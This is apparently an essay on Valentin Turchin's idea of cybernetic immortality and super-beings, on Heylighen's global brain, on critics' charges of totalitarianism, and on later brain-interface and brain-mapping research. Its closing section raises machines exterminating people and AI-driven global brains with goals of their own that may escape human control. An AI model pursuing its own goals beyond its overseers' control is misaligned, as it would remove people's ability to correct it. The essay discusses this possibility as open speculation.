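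So the value does not follow from the facts about genes and brains, which could at most show that a culture loses something when its creative members die. People would still have to choose whether to prevent that loss and what to give up for it. Someone who doesn't want to die already has a reason to want cybernetic immortality, and the argument from "evolutionary absurdity" adds little to it.

Turchin probably wanted the addition because he was worried about society as a whole. He believed that great civilisations depended on great religions, that the old religions were losing their hold, and that once industry had met people's basic needs, they would ask what to live for. He hoped that cybernetic immortality could replace the idea of the immortal soul. Having a part in cosmic evolution might fill that role, whereas a private wish to stay alive would not.

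### Old age in the super-brain

When the sceptic says that all this threatens human life as nature made it, Turchin describes a future in which people are born and grow up much as they do now. Later, "probably when aging becomes a problem", they connect their nervous systems to the "super-brain" of a super-being. As the body fails, more of the person's mental life presumably depends on the connection, until the mind is only a part of the "Supermind". Turchin says this merger comes "in addition" to normal life and "instead of death".

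He bases this order of events on a supposed law that the development of an individual roughly repeats the history of its species. Biologists gave up the strong form of that law long ago. His plan requires only the weaker idea that evolution builds on what already exists.

Turchin gives two reasons why survival should involve joining other people. First, speech and sight are poor channels between brains, so people with a direct link would have a great intellectual advantage. Second, anyone whose soul exists in a form like computer software will want somebody to look after it, update it and keep spare copies. The second reason supports having reliable caretakers, but that doesn't require sharing a mind with them.

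In Principia Cybernetica's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* (1993), Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin call it "an open question" whether the outcome would be an individual being or a society of beings. This is probably the most important question for a person deciding whether to connect, because the person may still exist in a society of minds, but a single mind may contain only someone else who remembers having been that person.

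The sceptic assumes that all this is for people in the distant future. "Not necessarily," says Turchin, who points to organisations that already keep dead bodies in liquid nitrogen in the hope that science will one day revive them. Short-term memory may be lost at death, but he thinks long-term memory might last for many hundreds of years at that temperature. When the sceptic objects that ice crystals damage the cells, Turchin accepts this but asks whether anyone can prove that nobody will ever solve the problem. He calls it "a question of faith", though not an absurd one.

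Nobody can prove such a thing, but the same is true of almost any hope. Turchin did not intend to have himself frozen, because "immortality costs money."

### The willing few and the "human plankton"

Turchin did not expect all of humanity to integrate. In the Manifesto, he and Joslyn compared life to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. People control the biosphere, yet simple organisms such as plankton still far outweigh them. They wrote that the will to immortality varies from person to person, and that the project would demand sacrifices, beginning with "a vehement drive to develop science". Because integration had to be voluntary, they thought that probably only a small part of mankind would choose it and that the others would live on as "human plankton".

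The sceptic sees this as a division into a race of masters and a race of slaves. Turchin replies that the division is "a result of my respect for your freedom". He says the sceptic need not integrate but must accept the consequences. The alternative, he argues, would be to compel everybody. When the sceptic suggests that nobody should integrate, Turchin answers that this would limit *his* freedom.

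This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to forbid integration, but it doesn't answer the objection about masters and slaves, which concerns the people who decline. Turchin predicted that linked groups would "seize the top level of control in the world", and people who refuse to join such a group haven't agreed to live under it. He demanded that the super-being preserve the free will of its members, as he believed bodies preserve the functions of their cells, but he offered outsiders no such guarantee. If immortality costs more than a professor in New York can afford, some people who want to join will also be excluded.

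Turchin and Joslyn also argued that the integrated minority would dominate because only its members could leave the solar system. A journey to a distant star might last dozens of generations, so mortal travellers would die on the way, and Turchin and Joslyn held that nobody decides to do something without being rewarded for it.

People do make sacrifices for results they will not see, and Turchin's account of creative immortality depends on this. Even if he was right about the reward, a long life would provide it without joining minds. Distance would also make a super-being hard to hold together, since a signal to the nearest star takes more than four years each way. And leaving for another star does not give a group power over the people who stay at home.

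Some of this language had softened by 1993. The Manifesto had stated that unintegrated humanity "will not be able to compete with the integrated part" and called the cosmos a "battlefield". The 1993 page about super-beings, which Heylighen also signed, drops the sentence about competition and calls the cosmos an "arena for evolution". It also drops the sentence that said everyone else would live as "human plankton", but keeps the phrase in the passage about rockets.

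The revision kept the claim that the integrated part "will ultimately control the Universe" and added that linked systems would have "advantages for survival", so the change is mostly one of tone. Turchin did not keep to the new tone in his own writing, since the talk of seizing control comes from the later dialogue.

### The charge of totalitarianism

Critics had been suspicious of Turchin's politics since the English edition of *The Inertia of Fear*. In *The Institutionalization of Values*, Turchin (1982) wrote that he was surprised by how many reviewers found his views "nonliberal". One of them, Michael Scammell, had said that Turchin "disagrees with political pluralism". Major James F. Kealey went furthest and, according to the dialogue, accused Turchin in a military college's quarterly of trying to justify "a new order as totalitarian as the one he left in disgust".

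Turchin's 1982 answer did not help much. He called for a consensus on ultimate values and proposed a "metaparty" or "metachurch" to integrate society. Readers replied in *Correspondence*. The theologian Robert Imbelli asked which values these were and who would be entitled to discern them. Harold Berman, a Harvard law professor, granted that Turchin wanted a genuine consensus, but saw a serious danger in demanding shared values without naming them. Italians and Germans had heard in the 1920s and 1930s that they needed a single will, and then their leaders had told them what it was.

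The Manifesto did name the values, and it immediately drew the same charge again. Principia Cybernetica's page about its critics lists the computer scientist Joseph Goguen as the most outspoken. He took words like "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous ideology. In the dialogue, the sceptic reads the Manifesto and is appalled because it reminds him of Stalin's planned economy.

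Turchin found the accusation absurd. He pointed out that most of *The Inertia of Fear* attacked Soviet totalitarianism, and said that the KGB had confiscated the first half of the manuscript and that he had to rewrite it from scratch. Bowsher (2023), in *Cybernetic Capitalism/Informational ‘Politics’*, also reads the book as an attempt at an anti-totalitarian, though utopian, society.

Turchin blamed the misunderstanding on terminology. He used "control" to cover even something as gentle as a mother's kiss. A hierarchy was only a partial order among lines of control, and hierarchies could intersect. For example, a colonel commands a regiment but may obey his wife, and mosquitoes control him when he is on holiday in Maine. By this standard, a democracy has at least as many hierarchies as a dictatorship. In his view, the West was freer than the Soviet Union because its hierarchies were of a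 different kind and intersected much more, with markets, banks and state regulation all acting on the same firm.

This is a good account of why Western societies are freer, but it counts against Turchin's forecast. Crossing hierarchies leave people free because no single hierarchy is on top everywhere, whereas a super-being that seized the top level of control in the world would be on top everywhere. In 1970 Turchin had wanted guarantees that no control structure would be final, but the Manifesto has no such rule. Its critics may have misread "control", but they had also read about plankton and a battlefield, and a technical definition of "control" doesn't make those harmless.

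He expected the quarrel to continue into the more distant future, with "integrationists" in conflict with everyone else. Conservatives would "cry murder" and liberals would complain of elitism and totalitarianism.

Heylighen gave a different reply in March 2000, in Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism*. He argued that the Soviet system lacked feedback, the most important part of cybernetic control. Planners issued orders with little regard for their effects, and could not even work out how many left shoes the population needed. He also answered the fear of a collective in which everyone thinks alike, such as the Borg in *Star Trek*. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had shown, in his law of requisite variety, that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. Heylighen concluded that a global organism would do best if its members made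 their own decisions and tried many different strategies. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently when some ants leave the trail.

Heylighen shows that suppressing people is inefficient, but inefficient states can last a long time, as the Soviet Union did, and rulers who watch their subjects closely have plenty of feedback. Ashby's law also requires only variety that helps the whole to survive, so it protects dissent only when dissent is useful. Heylighen was defending a superorganism that includes everybody, which is integration in width. His argument gives the members of a system some protection because the system needs their variety, but a super-being would not need the variety of people who had declined to join it.

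## What others made of the ideas, and how the forecasts stand in 2026

### From joined nerves to a learning web

The superorganism Heylighen defended in 2000 was rather different from Turchin's super-being. The web, which arrived in the early 1990s, connected people without joining their nervous systems. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, Heylighen used "global brain" for the intelligent network formed by all people together with their computers and communication links, and he listed "super-being" as Turchin's rough equivalent. But since 1989 Turchin had also used "super-being" for groups of volunteers that left out most of humanity. Anyone who uses the web is already part of the global brain without having to volunteer.

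Heylighen kept the idea of a link to the nervous system, but as a convenience; in the FAQ he suggested using it to order a pizza. In Principia Cybernetica's *Direct Interfaces into the Global Brain* (1997), he started from experiments in which people moved a cursor by thinking "up" or "down" while sensors read their brain waves. He imagined a thought passing from someone's brain to the web, gathering associations there and coming back "in a much enriched form". The link now connected a brain to a shared machine.

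Heylighen made a bigger change to Turchin's account of control. In Turchin's formula, a new controller, C, turns a collection of systems into a metasystem. Heylighen called the global brain "a prime example" of a metasystem transition, yet wrote that no person, organisation or computer controls it. He would presumably say that control can be spread over a whole network, and his design for a learning web gives some idea of how.

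He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen borrowed a rule from neuroscience: when two nerve cells fire in close succession, the connection between them grows stronger. If a reader opens two web pages within a short time, the server adds weight to the link between them, or creates one if none exists. Each page displays only links above a minimum weight. If many readers go from a page about dogs, through one about pets, to one about vets, the dog page will soon link directly to the vet page. Links that nobody follows will disappear. Control here means deciding which links people see, which is control in Turchin's gentle sense.

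This also gave Heylighen an answer to the problem of free riders, which had worried him and Campbell. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2012) argued that knowledge, unlike food, does not run out when people share it. Someone who puts a program or an article online has usually done the work anyway, and may gain a reputation and useful corrections. This kind of integration requires hardly any of the sacrifice Turchin had expected.

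Attention, though, is increasingly scarce, according to Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) in *The Third Story of the Universe*. They also note that false and emotional information spreads more easily. People who post it for gain use up a shared resource, so free riding has returned in another form. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, disputes Heylighen's 2007 expectation that worldwide communication would bring people's values closer together. Ronfeldt thinks the opposite has plainly happened and that competing superorganisms have become more likely. Turchin had also expected several super-beings, although he was thinking of volunteers, not great powers.

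In an interview published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Heylighen discussed freedom with the mathematician Ben Goertzel, with whom he had founded the Global Brain Group in 1996. Heylighen said people would have as much freedom as they wanted, because the global brain would rank its suggestions like a search engine and anyone could scroll past the first ones. He had little fear for himself, because he had questioned assumptions for most of his life. Goertzel replied that people who grow up with a more powerful global brain might not develop that habit or even want the freedom. Turchin had similarly worried in 1970 that somebody else would decide what later generations wanted. Goertzel also pointed out that Google does not explain its rankings. Heylighen answered only this second point, agreeing that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle because it hides manipulation.

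### History as a series of transitions

Cadell Last, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, used the theory to explain human history. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), he counts three transitions so far. In each, people gained control of a new energy source with the help of a new information medium.

| Organisation | Energy | Medium | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | Usually 100 to 250 people |
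| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Domesticated plants and animals | Writing | From 1,000 people to empires of 100 million |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Up to about 1.5 billion |
| A possible fourth level | Mainly solar power, perhaps fusion | The Internet | 8 to 12 billion |

Turchin had made a start on this in the dialogue on Principia Cybernetica, where he treats the first industrial revolution as control over natural sources of energy and the second as control over information. Last's version is easier to check because it is more specific. He holds that the new medium always comes before the new source of energy has stabilised. But farming began about 11,000 years ago by his own dating, and writing came more than 5,000 years later. The rule holds only if farming did not count as stable until states kept records. East Asia had paper, printing and movable type by 1041 without an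 industrial revolution, so the medium is evidently not enough by itself.

Last admits that he has more questions than answers about the fourth controller, a gap that Turchin's theory shared. The controller might be a world government, closer cooperation between states, stronger local government or something new.

### What the Brussels group kept

Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, noticed early on that the founders wanted different things. He described Turchin as the philosopher of the group, who wanted to make vague concepts gradually more exact, and Heylighen as more at ease with the chaos of the web. He also judged that the site, though popular, had "not really sparked a renaissance of cybernetic philosophy".

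The prediction of immortality outlasted that of linked nervous systems. In the 1999 version of Principia Cybernetica's *The Future of Humanity*, Heylighen and Joslyn still predicted that individuals would become cybernetically immortal at the next level of evolution, alongside the appearance of a global brain. On his Free University of Brussels page, *Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen calls the Principia Cybernetica project "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death in 2010, but he still believes that humanity is going through a metasystem transition.

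*The Third Story* keeps Turchin's ambition to offer people a purpose that fits with science, now that religion has lost much of its authority. Where Turchin offered immortality, Heylighen and colleagues offer "fitness and synergy", meaning work towards a fuller integration of humanity, its technology and the ecosystem. Few people will find this goal frightening, and it leaves out the immortal minority that was supposed to rule, but it is also vaguer. The paper cites Turchin for the point that a map does not determine where someone should go. If that is right, the universe's tendency towards greater complexity does not determine what people should aim for either.

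The group's practical work is small in scale. In *Collective Thinking*, Heylighen describes a public experiment called the Noosphere Lab, in which about thirty people edited the same Google document at once to see what makes collective thought intelligent or confused.

### Survival in a computer that knows its user

The web also gave Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen a new idea of how a person might live on after death. In the 1997 version of their page on cybernetic immortality on Principia Cybernetica, they imagined a computer that works with one person for so long that it can anticipate "every reaction or desire". Since the two always work together, it becomes meaningless to separate them. When the person dies, the computer "might carry on as if nothing had happened", and they thought one could then say that the person's mind had survived.

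Turchin's own definition of a model, in the dialogue, is a good way to test this. Let W₁ be a state of the world and M(W₁) the way a system represents it. An action, a, changes the world to W₂. The system has a procedure, Fₐ, that imitates the effect of the action, and its model is correct if

Fₐ(M(W₁)) = M(W₂).

In other words, working out the result in the model has to give the same answer as acting and then looking. If the user takes the place of the world, W₁ is the user's state before a friend makes a remark, and W₂ is the state afterwards. A computer that satisfies the equation can predict how the user will react. But M normally leaves out a great deal, so the computer can predict every reaction correctly while containing very little of what went on in the user's head.

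Simulating a mind may be different from simulating an eclipse, because a simulated calculator really does add. If a person is a pattern of organisation, as Turchin believed, then anything with the same pattern is the same person, whatever it is made of. This is a serious view, but it requires the computer to reproduce the user's inner organisation, and anticipating the user's reactions falls well short of showing that it has. Bendle (2002), a critic of such ideas, quotes the literary scholar Katherine Hayles on the belief that "information can circulate unchanged among different material substrates". If the body does part of the thinking, the pattern may not survive transfer to a computer.

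Turchin and his colleagues also supplied an objection. They wanted immortality partly because people never express most of what they know. A computer that learns from what its user says and does will miss that knowledge. It will also be best at predicting habits, whereas Turchin wanted to save the ability to have new ideas.

The usual objection to the pattern view is that a copy is someone else. Suppose the computer gets everything right, and someone starts it a year before the user dies. There are then two minds, one in a hospital bed and one in a machine, with different experiences, and either could go on without the other. It is hard to see how the death of the first could turn the second into the person who died. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered that identity matters less than people think, and that it is enough if someone carries on with the right memories and intentions. For evolution,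 as Turchin described it, a copy of Newton would do just as well as Newton, though that might not console the boy who had realised that he was going to die.

In his interview with Goertzel, Heylighen discussed how to tell whether something has feelings. He said it doesn't matter whether someone is "in reality" a human being, a zombie or a robot, because "what counts is how you behave". Identical behaviour could at most show that the computer has a mind *like* the user's. Heylighen may not think that talk is enough to show even this, since he published an essay titled "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, in March 2026.

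The 1997 idea is strongest if user and computer really merge. If a stroke destroys part of a man's brain and the rest keeps working, his family will usually say that he survived. One could test for a merger by asking what would happen if the computer were switched off while its user was alive and well. If he lost only the help it gave him, the computer was predicting him. If he could no longer remember his childhood or make decisions, it had become part of him, and that part could outlive his body. Prediction alone therefore does not preserve a person. A merger might preserve part of one, but it would probably need a much closer connection than a keyboard.

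### Memes, ponds and the Enlightenment

Elan Moritz approached survival in terms of memes in *Metasystems, Memes and Cybernetic Immortality*, a paper for the 1995 special issue. In their introduction on Principia Cybernetica, Heylighen and Joslyn summarise it as a discussion of how cybernetically immortal "beings" might evolve, and they warn that there was no consensus yet on many of the issue's topics. Memes avoid the problem of the copy, because a tune that a million people sing is still one tune, and it survives as long as somebody sings it. But most of the memes in one person's head are also in other people's heads, so what distinguishes that person is probably the particular combination. This again raises the question of whether a copied combination is the same person.

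Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, considers cybernetic immortality too narrow an ideal. In Metanexus' *H-*, he takes it to mean moving one's consciousness into a computer, and treats it as the extreme of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. He argues that its supporters mistake the conscious, reasoning mind for the timeless essence of a human being, an idea that Enlightenment thinkers invented. In his view, they would discard the body and the unconscious and so freeze humanity in one historical form. He also expects the result to surprise them, because a different material set-up brings out a different self.

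Turchin expected immortal persons to change beyond recognition, so the charge of freezing doesn't fit him very well. The charge of narrowing fits better. He identified the soul with the highest level of control, and ranked science above art because science, unlike art, can leave the human mind. He wrote that art has to appeal to the soul and has natural limits because the human body and soul stay constant. He also promised that "nothing human will be lost", but if people came to differ from us as much as we do from viruses, Bach's music would presumably mean nothing to them.

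Pickering had a rival fantasy that is surprisingly close to the 1997 page. The British cyberneticians Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask imagined training a natural system, such as a pond, to run a factory. The manager would reward its good moves until he could leave it in charge. Pickering calls this a "genuinely cybernetic immortality" because the pond inherits the manager's competence. The example also shows why inheriting competence isn't survival, since nobody would think the retired manager had become the pond.

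### Direct links between brains

In 1970 Turchin had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly. Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues did this with three people at a time in BrainNet, which they described in *Scientific Reports* in 2019. Two senders watched a game like Tetris. A receiver had to decide whether to rotate the falling block, but could not see the gap it had to fit. Each sender answered yes or no by staring at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head then made them see a flash of light for yes and no flash for no. The senders saw the receiver's choice and had one chance to correct it.

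Five groups played 16 rounds each and were right 81.25 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's messages, the receivers learned to rely on the other sender. Turchin argued for joining nervous systems because a direct link would be far better than speech, but each message in this experiment was a single yes or no, which the senders could have said aloud faster.

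Implants carry much more, but mostly from a brain to a computer. In August 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had decoded sentences which people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Their system could also pick up numbers that participants were silently counting, so they tested a password that a user had to think before decoding began. Turchin wanted a super-being to protect its members' free will, which would require at least a safeguard of this kind. By January 2026, 21 people had joined the trials of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company.

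In 2025, Chad Bouton's group in New York came closer to joining two people. They connected a paralysed man's brain implant to another person's hand, so that he could open and close the hand by thought while sensors on its fingers sent signals back to his brain. One person can therefore, to some extent, act and feel through another's body. This is real progress towards what Turchin forecast, but nobody has shared a memory or a train of thought this way, and there is no sign of a higher consciousness above the people involved.

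### Moving a mind to another medium

Researchers have got furthest with flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple computer model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and trigger feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, although other software calculated the detailed leg movements.

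Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped a whole one at this level of detail. Even a complete map would not be enough, because it would not record how strong each connection is or how the cells change as they learn. The fly model gives all its neurons the same simplified properties and contains none of a particular fly's memories. Turchin thought an object is its history, so he would have considered those memories the part that mattered.

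Researchers have partly answered the sceptic's complaint about ice crystals. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize for a pig's brain stored at very low temperature without ice damage and with its connections apparently intact. The researchers had first filled the brain with a chemical fixative, which rules out reviving the tissue, so such a brain could at best be copied.

### Machines without people

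Near the end of the dialogue on Principia Cybernetica, the sceptic asks whether artificial creatures might replace us in a "mineral" evolution. Turchin answers that this has in a way begun, with pacemakers, but that people are "extremely unlikely" to build independent creatures which exterminate them. He argues that evolution builds on what exists, and that starting from scratch would throw away billions of years of results. He therefore expects the future to belong to combinations of human and machine that are more human than machine, and considers a malicious virus the greater danger. Yet in the first part of the same text he hopes for artificial minds that will one day, perhaps, "go beyond what is possible for us". By late 2026, AI systems that were not connected to human brains were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

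This removes Turchin's reason for thinking that machines won't exterminate people, though it doesn't mean they will. Developers trained their systems on a vast amount of human writing, so the machines build on human achievements without being attached to humans. Heylighen had expected the global brain to have an advantage over AI because it could draw on all the knowledge in documents and people's heads, while AI researchers struggled to get knowledge into their programs. The documents turned out to be just as useful to AI. Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, now expects increasingly powerful AI systems to connect people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into global brains with goals of their own, and asks how anyone would control them. These global brains would combine humans and machines, as Turchin predicted, but the human part might be the smaller one.
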